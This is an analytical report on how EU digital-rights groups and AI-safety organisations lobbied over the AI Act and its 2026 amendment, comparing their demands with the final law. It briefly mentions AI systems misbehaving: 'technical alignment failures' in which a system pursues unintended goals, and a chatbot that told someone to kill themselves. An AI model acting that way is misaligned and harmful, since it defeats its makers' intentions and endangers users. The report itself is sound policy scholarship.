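# Digital-rights organisations and catastrophic-risk groups in Brussels AI policy

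## The two groups of organisations and the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI, attaches duties to many others, and places separate duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Two groups of non-profit organisations lobbied over it from the first proposal in 2021 to the amendment of 2026. Rights groups, which are digital-rights, human-rights and consumer organisations, focus on discrimination, surveillance and harm to consumers. Safety groups focus on large-scale or catastrophic harm that highly capable AI might cause. The two have sometimes campaigned together and sometimes accused each other of drawing lawmakers' attention to the wrong danger.

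This report groups organisations by the main concern they name in their own documents. It could instead group them by their funders or their staff's former employers, but people on both sides argue about those things, so using them would settle the argument in advance. Relying on organisations' own documents has a weakness, because they write their mission pages for donors and supporters, and their day-to-day work may be rather different.

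### Rights groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the central organisation on the digital-rights side. Ten privacy and civil-liberties organisations from seven EU countries founded it in Berlin on 8 June 2002 and chose Brussels as its base, according to the founding press release, EDRi's *European Digital Rights* (2002). It has since grown to more than 50 organisations, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*. On its page *Who we are*, EDRi says that its purpose is "to defend and advance digital rights across the continent" and that AI, combined with location and biometric data, can "amplify social, racial and environmental injustices".

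Consumer groups from six countries set up BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, in 1962. It is based in Brussels and now represents 42 consumer organisations in 31 countries. BEUC's *Who we are* lists unfair treatment, rip-offs and dangerous products as old complaints, and AI among the newer ones, along with the climate crisis and the cost of medicines.

Access Now grew out of the 2009 Iranian election, when a team of technologists helped people there get back online. It now has more than 130 team members on five continents and a registered office in Belgium. It describes its work as defending the digital rights of "people and communities at risk".

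AlgorithmWatch focuses more narrowly on automated decisions and their effects on people. It works from Berlin and Zurich, and its four founders include the journalist Matthias Spielkamp, its executive director. In *Vision, Mission & Values*, it calls for "freedom instead of surveillance" and for justice and equality in place of "favoritism and discrimination".

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) came to AI less directly. Its core subject is the freedom to organise and protest. It began in Hungary, where it supported the first laws for civil-society organisations in Central and Eastern Europe, and moved to The Hague in 2018. In EDRi's *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), ECNL said that the words "artificial intelligence" intimidated many organisations and kept them away from AI policy, and that it wanted to bring them in because regulating AI is "very much a human rights and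 civic freedoms issue".

These five organisations are not all independent of one another. Access Now presented itself as an EDRi member in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2016), and ECNL has been an EDRi affiliate since 2021. EDRi also coordinates a coalition on AI. In their guide to enforcing the AI Act, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), all of ECNL, thank the coalition's members.

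### Safety groups

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, is the best known of these in Brussels. *Our mission* dates its founding to 2014 and gives its aims as steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks" and reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Volunteers ran the institute at first, and it now has more than 20 full-time staff around the world. Its *About us* page warns that badly managed technology could push humanity "to the brink of extinction". The institute also lists among its principles that people and the Earth "are being harmed right now".

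The institute also runs a website that explains the AI Act, and people outside its circle use it as a reference. An older text there, the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, dates from when the Act was still a proposal. It lists two European priorities, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, and mentions that the institute works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its positions. The institute has since hardened its tone, and now holds that companies are developing the most advanced AI in an unsafe and unaccountable way.

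Other organisations are newer and harder to place. Two Dutch-based entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, conceived the Centre for Future Generations in 2021, and it opened its Brussels headquarters in 2023. *Our mission* describes the centre's concern as "humanity's ability to harness powerful emerging technologies", which is broad enough to include neurotechnology and climate interventions. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the centre announced that its work on advanced AI, the part most relevant here, would move to an independent foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel. It said it was doing so because preparing for AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, had gone "from a niche concern to a mainstream priority" in the European institutions, though the centre is an interested party in judging its own field. Arq focuses on the challenges of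 the most advanced systems, which puts it closer to the safety side than the centre is.

Some safety groups work on EU policy from national capitals. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, wants to build "a culture of AI safety at the French and European level", and much of its early work was teaching, through bootcamps and an accredited course at the École normale supérieure. The KIRA Center is a think tank in Berlin. Its European policy lead, Philip Fox, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, according to Europe 2031's *About* page. One person's work is weak evidence for classifying a whole think tank, so KIRA is only provisionally counted as a safety group here.

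The AI safety community in Brussels was small for a long time. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő Gáspár, co-director of the European Network for AI Safety, wrote that the city had "several think tanks" but no group with paid staff to connect the people in them. He posted the appeal on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. A reader who had taken part in a fellowship on EU technology policy replied that the programme accepted 12 of about 300 applicants for eight weeks of training, and that many fellows went on to six-month internships at think tanks or civil-society organisations.

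### Bodies that fit neither side neatly

Pour Demain, a think tank of Swiss origin, works on general-purpose AI, the safety groups' main subject, but doesn't use their vocabulary. An OECD profile of its EU policy lead, *Jimmy Farrell*, describes an organisation "at the interface between technology and policy" that drafts recommendations on general-purpose AI. Farrell previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee. The Future Society is similar. It works on the governance of advanced models, but its best-known event is the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. ECNL sent Vanja Skoric to the Paris edition, which prepared proposals for France's 2025 AI summit.

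The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, studies both kinds of regulation. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the US Center for Democracy and Technology, leans clearly towards the rights groups. In July 2025 it wrote a letter with BEUC, EDRi and ECNL against delaying the Act (post shared by the European Civic Forum, 2025). Its parent, though, is a Washington policy organisation with a much broader technology agenda. Mozilla, which combines a foundation with a company that makes a web browser, promotes an open internet. In January 2026 its foundation co-hosted a lunch in the European Parliament on publicly run AI (Open Future, *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). Avaaz is a global petition network, and AI is one of its many campaigns.

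### Regulation by use and regulation by model

The Act sorts AI in two ways because lawmakers wrote it in two stages. The 2021 proposal regulated uses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added rules for models during negotiations.

The Act's rules on use prohibit some practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. They also regulate high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring and employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and courts and elections. There is an exception for minor or preparatory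 tasks. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Before using such a system, public bodies and some private users must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how the system may affect people's rights.

This half of the law suits the rights groups because the harms they describe happen where AI is used, such as when an employer's software rejects an applicant or a welfare office's software flags a family for fraud. These systems don't need advanced models, so a rule based only on model size would cover neither.

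Hungary is the clearest example. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed LGBTQI+ demonstrations and widened police use of facial recognition, and observers later saw facial-recognition vans at Pride events in Budapest and Pécs. ECNL's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) says that ECNL, EDRi and two civil-liberties organisations argued in a joint analysis that the law probably breached the AI Act's ban, and that more than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. ECNL calls the case the first real test of the Act, but acknowledges that the practice was still unchallenged a year later. The claim that the law breaches the Act therefore remains the campaigners' own interpretation.

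The rules on models apply to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. Every provider of such a model has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents,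 and secure the models against theft.

Safety groups need this half of the Act because the danger that concerns them exists before anyone has chosen a use for a model. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can do so inside a homework helper or a customer-service tool, and neither product is on the high-risk list. Only the developer can test for that ability and restrain it before release. The Act therefore gives supervision to one central body, the AI Office in the European Commission. According to the Commission, the office's tasks include evaluating what models can do and asking providers to take corrective action.

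Neither group's concerns match one half of the Act exactly. The definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, which gives the rights groups a stake in the model rules, and ECNL lists the Code of Practice for general-purpose models among its subjects. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, one of the Future of Life Institute's two European priorities. ECNL complains that governments stretch "national security" to escape scrutiny of surveillance. A single product can fall under both halves. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, must respect the prohibitions and, if its use is high-risk, meet the high-risk duties. The rules for the underlying model depend on properties such as its degree of autonomy.

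### Timeline

Lawmakers settled the text of the AI Act in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the final version of a law. Much of the detail for model providers came afterwards in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted with nearly 1,000 participants. Providers can follow the Code or show by other means that they comply with the Act.

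| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement in trilogue |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the Act and delays some duties |
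| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |

*AI Act* (Khayat, 2026) dates the Code to July and calls its publication controversial. The year between the duties taking effect and their enforcement was meant to give providers time to work with the AI Office before the Commission could demand information, access to models or recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The amendment moved fast by EU standards, and by 5 March 2026 the governments were on their third compromise draft (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

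### Kinds of evidence

The records of how the two groups affected the law, and each other, are partial. A group's demands can be compared with the final text, but companies and governments often asked for the same clause, so a match does not show whose request counted. Published criticism makes disagreements explicit, though it comes from the few people who like to write polemics. Signature lists record agreement with one text on one day. They do not show who did the work, and they can count a network and its members as separate voices. Successive drafts of the Code of Practice show what changed but not why. Funding records show who paid, and seldom what the donor expected. Records of meetings with officials list the participants and a topic, and omit phone calls and conversations at conferences. Self-reports from the organisations fill some of the gaps, but the samples are small. The European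 AI & Society Fund's (2023) survey on how ready civil society was for the Act's next stage covered nine organisations, one of which felt it had the skills.

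## What each side asked lawmakers for and what the law contains

The rights groups set out their demands in joint statements in November 2021 and July 2023. The Future of Life Institute set out its own in position papers, the most detailed of them in 2022 and 2023. These demands can be compared with the law clause by clause, and they overlap more than the Act's division between uses and models suggests. The institute asked for several things that the rights groups also wanted, including one that neither side got.

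### The rights groups' demands

EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other organisations drafted the coalition's first list of demands, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which circulates under Amnesty International's name. They objected to the basic design of the Commission's proposal, which sorted AI systems into risk levels in advance. They argued that risk also depends on who uses a system and where, which nobody can fully know beforehand.

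They therefore wanted more bans. The biggest would cover remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The drafters wanted this ban to apply to private companies as well as the police, and to recorded as well as live video. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing and some profiling of migrants and asylum seekers.

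Their other main complaint was that the proposal put nearly all the duties on the companies that make AI systems and very few on the organisations that use them. They asked that every user of a high-risk system carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it and upload the result to a public database. They also wanted people affected by a decision to have a right to an explanation and a remedy. Other goals covered access for disabled people, energy use and technical standards. None of the nine goals mentions general-purpose AI.

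The coalition's second list of demands, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU*, came out on 12 July 2023, as trilogue began. It had the support of 150 organisations, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). The list repeated most of the earlier demands and also opposed changes lawmakers had made since. Article 6 of the Commission's proposal classified any system with a use listed in the Act as high-risk. Parliament and the Council wanted to add a test of whether the system posed a significant risk, which developers would apply to their own products. The coalition wanted the test deleted because it expected large companies to under-classify their systems.

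The statement addressed general-purpose AI only in its last bullet point. The coalition asked for clear duties on providers, so that smaller companies and users would not carry burdens better suited to the original developers. A workshop that AlgorithmWatch ran that month with a University of Amsterdam research lab produced a fuller position. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) collects the recommendations of the academics and activists who took part. It appeared in September, three months before the political deal.

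### The coalition's verdict

In April 2024, eleven people from about eight of these organisations went through the near-final law demand by demand. Their joint analysis, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), is sour in tone but records a fair number of partial wins.

The coalition takes credit for the impact assessment, and this claim is more believable than most of its kind because the Commission's proposal didn't include the duty and it is hard to see which company would have lobbied for it. The coalition still found the duty weak. Users must list the risks to people but have no explicit duty to prevent them, and late in the talks negotiators removed a requirement to consult outsiders. Police and migration authorities don't have to publish even a summary of their assessments.

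Lawmakers accepted the idea of banning some surveillance but narrowed nearly all of the bans. The Act prohibits live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. It prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, but not by police or border guards. It prohibits using profiling alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, but not software that predicts where crime will happen. Facial recognition on recordings is legal, and the coalition argued that one clause might allow it on suspicion of any crime. The coalition's members were angriest about migration, where they concluded that none of the bans meaningfully applied.

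Digital-rights organisations failed to get the filter removed from Article 6 of the AI Act. The filter lets a provider declare that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk, though the provider must then enter the system in a register. The organisations also failed to prevent an exemption for national security, which applies whether a state agency or a private contractor runs the system.

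Two of the judgements look too harsh. The coalition objected that public-interest organisations could not lodge complaints, but the Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain, which includes NGOs. It does not require the authority to investigate, however. The analysis also omits social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. The 2021 proposal banned it only for public authorities, and the final text extends the ban to companies, as the coalition had asked.

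### The Future of Life Institute's demands

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, nearly four months before the coalition's first list. According to an unsigned *Literature note on Future of Life*, the paper made the protection of fundamental rights one of its three headings. The note is weak evidence, but the institute's later papers are consistent with it.

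The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) has ten sections, the first on general-purpose AI. Other sections ask for whistleblower protection, an individual right to complain, disclosure of conflicts of interest, better-staffed regulators and an EU record of accidents. The institute cites BEUC in support of a more flexible high-risk list and AlgorithmWatch in support of more transparency. In arguing for whistleblower protection, it links to coverage of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. The paper gives little sign that the institute's founders were worried about extinction.

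The two sides had one real disagreement in that period, over manipulation. The Commission had proposed banning AI that distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The rights groups wanted to remove the harm condition, arguing that manipulation itself violates a person's autonomy. The institute wanted the ban to cover harm to society as a whole, but supported adding the word "significant" to avoid overreach. The final clause requires significant harm, which is closer to the institute's version, although it covers harm to persons and groups and not to society at large.

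The institute's focus narrowed after ChatGPT. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wrote for the trilogue that July and made five recommendations, all about general-purpose AI or its supervision. They wanted:

- a definition broad enough to catch every general-purpose system, including open-source ones and systems that can act by themselves
- an outside assessment before release, by an accredited body
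- "know-your-customer" checks, an idea from banking, in which the developer finds out what its business customers do with the system and can cut them off
- an end to a clause that let developers escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions
- a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement.

Their reasons had changed as well. They still cited bias and disinformation, but had added cheap chemical and biological weapons and "technical alignment failures", in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. The paper contains no requests on biometric surveillance, predictive policing or impact assessments.

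Brakel and Uuk also criticised the Article 6 filter, under which "the entity profiting from a product decides if it is safe to sell", but unlike the digital-rights organisations, they did not ask lawmakers to delete it. They used it to argue for a strong central enforcer, and their suggested wording for Article 6 keeps the test of significant risk and adds risks to society.

### Demands and outcomes

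| Demand | Who asked | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public | Rights groups | Bans live use by police, with exceptions; treats use on recordings as high-risk | Ban unchanged; safeguards for recordings wait until December 2027 |
| Ban predictive policing | Rights groups | Bans predictions about a person that rest only on profiling | Unchanged |
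| Ban emotion recognition | Rights groups | Bans it at work and in education | Unchanged |
| Remove the Article 6 filter | Rights groups (the institute criticised it) | Keeps it; providers must register exempted systems | Still requires registration, but no summary of reasons |
| Impact assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Rights groups | Covers public bodies and some private users | Starts in December 2027 |
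| Right to complain to an authority | **Both** | Included, with no duty to investigate | AI Office may also act on complaints |
| Allow new areas on the high-risk list | **Both** | Allows new uses only within the eight existing areas | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose developers | **Both**, the coalition only from 2023 | Basic duties for all, more for models with systemic risk | Unchanged and on schedule |
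| Outside assessment before release; customer checks | Institute | Neither | Neither |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Institute | Included | Unchanged |
| Independent EU agency | Institute | AI Office inside the Commission | AI Office gains powers over some AI products |

The high-risk list is the clearest case where both sides lost. The rights coalition, BEUC and the Future of Life Institute all objected that the Commission could add new uses to the list but no new areas. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also on the safety side, had asked in August 2021 for more room to add systems (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). Lawmakers kept the limit, so the EU would have to amend the law itself to cover dangerous AI outside the eight listed areas.

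*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) coded positions on the Act on a larger scale, using replies to the Commission's public consultations. It found that all types of non-state actor supported some regulation, but business was less worried about the dangers and more in favour of light rules. The study compared business with other actors, so its results can't show how rights groups differed from safety groups.

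### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 tied almost every duty to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares. A model that can write adverts, translate and answer medical questions has no single purpose, so the proposal did not cover its developer.

General-purpose AI first entered the draft AI Act as an exclusion. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a new Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any duty. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* both describe the proposal this way. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have borne all the duties for that tool.

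France took over the chair and reversed this in May 2022. Its draft deleted the exclusion and added Articles 4a to 4c, which placed some duties on general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022)). The governments kept general-purpose AI in the position they adopted unanimously that December, but left the Commission to adapt the duties later through implementing acts, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

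Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. In April 2023, before it voted, a group led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research body, published a brief for EU lawmakers. Gebru, Alex Hanna and Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz were among its authors, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* argues that general-purpose AI carries serious risks, that the Act must not exempt it, and that the rules have to cover a wide range of technologies. The group based its case on harms that people were already suffering, not on future catastrophe. The brief shows that regulating the model itself was never only a safety-group idea. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* also argued for the same safeguards on general-purpose AI as on other systems, with duties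 split between those who develop it and those who adapt it.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). That position included a new Article 28b on "foundation models", large models that other companies build on.

The deal nearly collapsed over this dispute in November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to back the compromise that Spain, then holding the Council presidency, was drafting (Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*). The three governments preferred codes of conduct to binding rules for the models. Spain responded in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, by splitting the models into the two tiers that the Act now has. Providers could show compliance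 by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

Negotiators kept the two tiers but lowered the threshold for the upper one. The Spanish draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The Act sets the line at 10^25, so more models fall into the upper tier. Negotiators also reduced the obligations on the lower tier, possibly in exchange. The draft would have required every provider of general-purpose models to evaluate them, while the Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The draft's threshold of 10,000 registered business users remains among the criteria the Commission uses to designate further models.

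### The institute's influence on those rules

Politico reported in 2022 that the Future of Life Institute had real influence on how general-purpose AI was treated. The timing gives this some support. The institute proposed new Articles 4a, 4b and 4c in March 2022, and two months later the French text added general-purpose AI in new articles with the same numbers. Hardly any NGOs had a detailed proposal on general-purpose AI at the time, and the rights coalition had not mentioned the subject.

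But the institute also borrowed wording from the Council, unless someone at the institute had supplied it privately in 2021. In March 2022 the institute defined a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions", and listed examples from speech recognition to translation. The Slovenian text had used the same phrase and list four months earlier.

In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), the Future of Life Institute credited the German conservative Axel Voss with a version of its proposal in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. It noted that France was already considering moving the article to 4a after comments from several governments. It took its main economic argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, which had warned that small European firms would end up paying for the compliance of American models. The paper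 resembles what a digital-rights group might publish, and its examples of harm are a chatbot that told someone to kill themselves, anti-Muslim bias and leaked personal data.

The law contains little of what the institute asked for. The French draft covered only general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, while the institute wanted it to cover all general-purpose systems. The Council's position let developers assess themselves and contained the escape clause that Brakel and Uuk were still trying to remove in July 2023. They also urged lawmakers not to split general-purpose AI into classes with different burdens, arguing that companies would design their products to fall into the lighter one. The final Act has two classes, and it requires neither outside assessment before release nor checks on customers.

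The institute probably helped get general-purpose AI onto the agenda in early 2022, when few others were paying attention, and Politico's report is believable to that extent. That does not show that the institute designed the rules. After ChatGPT came out that November, lawmakers had little need for a think tank to persuade them that general-purpose AI mattered.

### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the balance between the two halves of the law. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Khayat). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and less than a week before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

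Those duties now start later. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the rules for systems on the Act's list of uses, such as hiring, welfare and policing, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delays the rules for systems built into regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

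| Part of the Act | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | In force since February 2025 | No change |
| Rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk systems by use | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New bans on sexual images | None | December 2026 |

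The postponed provisions include nearly everything the rights groups had won outside the bans: the impact assessment, the checks on training data and the duty of human oversight. The coalition had wanted to ban police from running facial recognition on recordings, but the Act's safeguards for this use are also postponed until the end of 2027. Data-protection law and national law still apply to it.

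For many systems the delay will amount to an exemption, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys a hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 can go on using it for years without the rules ever applying to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Older general-purpose models must also comply, and the Act gives their providers until August 2027 to bring them into line.

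Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, called the amendment "more cosmetic than real" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Brussels had only bought itself time, in her view. That undersells some small permanent changes:

- A provider that uses the Article 6 filter still has to register its system and name the exception it relies on. It no longer has to summarise its reasons, which was the part that would have let outsiders argue.
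- Equality bodies and other rights authorities now go through the market regulator to get a company's documents.
- Companies must support AI literacy among their staff, where the 2024 text told them to try to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in any AI system or model, if they meet strict conditions. The 2024 text allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. It could help against discrimination and it carries an obvious privacy cost, so the rights groups have reason to be of two minds.

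The amendment also added bans, due to apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was among the demands in the coalition's two statements or the institute's papers of 2022 and 2023. A system can be banned even if its maker never intended it to produce such material, if people can easily and repeatedly get it to do so and the maker has no reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers applied a test of what a system can do, which is how safety groups think about models, to the kind of personal harm that rights groups work on.

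The AI Office in Brussels now has sole charge of supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records and fine companies. This partly provides the strong central enforcer that Brakel and Uuk wanted. Exceptions to the Office's remit include critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police and border authorities provide, so national regulators still supervise much of what worries the rights groups.

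The delay fell mainly on the rules the rights groups cared about, while the general-purpose rules stayed on schedule. The official reason, according to Khayat, was that negotiators wanted the standards and support measures that explain the high-risk duties to be in place first. General-purpose providers already had their Code of Practice, and their duties had been in force for a year, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules already in effect. The rights coalition had warned in 2021 against relying on standards bodies, which it called opaque and dominated by industry. Five years later, its main gains were delayed because the standards were missing.

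Nothing in the institute's papers suggests that it wanted this outcome. While Parliament and the Council were negotiating the delay, the institute was working on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In April, Uuk (2026) sent the Commission *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, which comments on how the Commission should test these models and penalise their providers.

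## Published criticism between the two sides

The two sides rarely contradicted each other in what they asked of lawmakers. They were harsher in articles and position papers, where most of the attacks came from the rights side. Access Now published the angriest criticism in 2024, and AlgorithmWatch published the most careful in 2025. The dispute goes back to two open letters from the spring of 2023.

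### The 2023 letters

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Fortune (2023) noted that the institute wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how to verify it. The institute also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No major lab stopped, but Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, reported that a US Senate hearing had cited the letter and that the European Parliament had sent a formal reply.

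The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and proposed no specific action. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, neither of whom had signed the March letter. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

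Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported objections to the March letter's longtermist supporters, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said that people had repeatedly used them "to divert attention from present harms", Techdirt reported.

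Human-rights organisations mostly criticised the companies. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) found a "brutal double irony" in the May statement, because the people warning about the technology were building it and had the power to make it safe, an objection that does not depend on whether the danger is real.

### What Access Now and EDRi staff said

In *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, an explainer published on 24 May 2023, Access Now wrote that there was "no danger" of systems like GPT-4 seizing power. It called existential risk "sci-fi speculation" and listed harms already happening: software that monitors workers, fraud detection that flags innocent welfare claimants, bad machine translation in refugees' cases, and discriminatory policing.

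By 2024 the criticism had hardened. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* lists the effective altruism community among the threats to AI rules based on human rights, alongside industry lobbying and the exemptions in the AI Act. It describes a "mushrooming" of advocacy groups, often with "future" in their names. It says that some on the fringes have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies, and that the moderates take a "radically utilitarian" approach that conflicts with human rights. It also says that regulators are wasting energy on science-fiction risks that "will never materialize".

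Access Now does not name the organisations it criticises, so no particular group can answer the charge. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations all fit the description, though they do different work. The eugenics accusation has an older source. The Star's *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) reports that Timnit Gebru has called longtermism "eugenics under a different name" and pointed out that Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. An idea's origins may be a good reason to distrust its promoters, but they have no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

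EDRi's staff seem not to have addressed existential risk publicly. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, Sarah Chander, EDRi's senior policy adviser, spoke to Context for *What does the AI Act mean for digital rights in the EU* about surveillance in public spaces, risk scores for crime and welfare fraud, and illegal pushbacks at borders.

### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the fullest argument from the rights side in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They criticise effective altruism, longtermism and talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define longtermism in its strong form, as the view that far-future effects should dominate present decisions.

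The critics first object to technological determinism. They argue that once somebody assumes AGI may arrive, everybody is soon planning as if it will. The debate then narrows to how to align a superintelligence with human values, and citizens no longer get to ask which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits. As evidence, the critics cite Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that business can go on as usual only if current trends stop.

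The charge of determinism works against Altman but is weak against the safety groups that want a pause, since people don't campaign to stop something they consider inevitable. Loi and colleagues' example of pessimistic determinism is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, whose title is a demand to shut down AI development.

Loi and colleagues also criticise longtermists for false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by its value to get its expected value. For extinction, the probabilities are experts' personal opinions about an event with no precedent, but longtermists treat them like the known odds of a coin flip. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists may be biased towards dangers with short, easily modelled causes and overlook slow ones, such as rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate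 against any threat. They call this path comparably plausible to misaligned AI, though on the evidence they give it is just as speculative. They admit that showing the bias would take empirical research.

The third weakness is an illusion of neutrality. Nobody favours extinction, so an agenda built around preventing it seems to be above politics. The formulas add to that impression, but they put rights-based views at a disadvantage because they can account for lives but not adequately for dignity or justice.

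The paper concludes that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while these frameworks dominate. It argues that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparable in importance to extinction without giving up their method, which always ranks extinction higher.

The paper also makes large concessions. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously and that highly capable models need urgent governance. It accepts that future people matter morally but says that caring about them does not require this arithmetic. In a footnote, it says it is appropriate for Anthropic and OpenAI to prioritise testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safety groups wanted much the same from the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The paper describes the Future of Life Institute as influential but quotes none of the institute's proposals, so it does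 not show how much the two organisations disagree about law.

### The arithmetic without future generations

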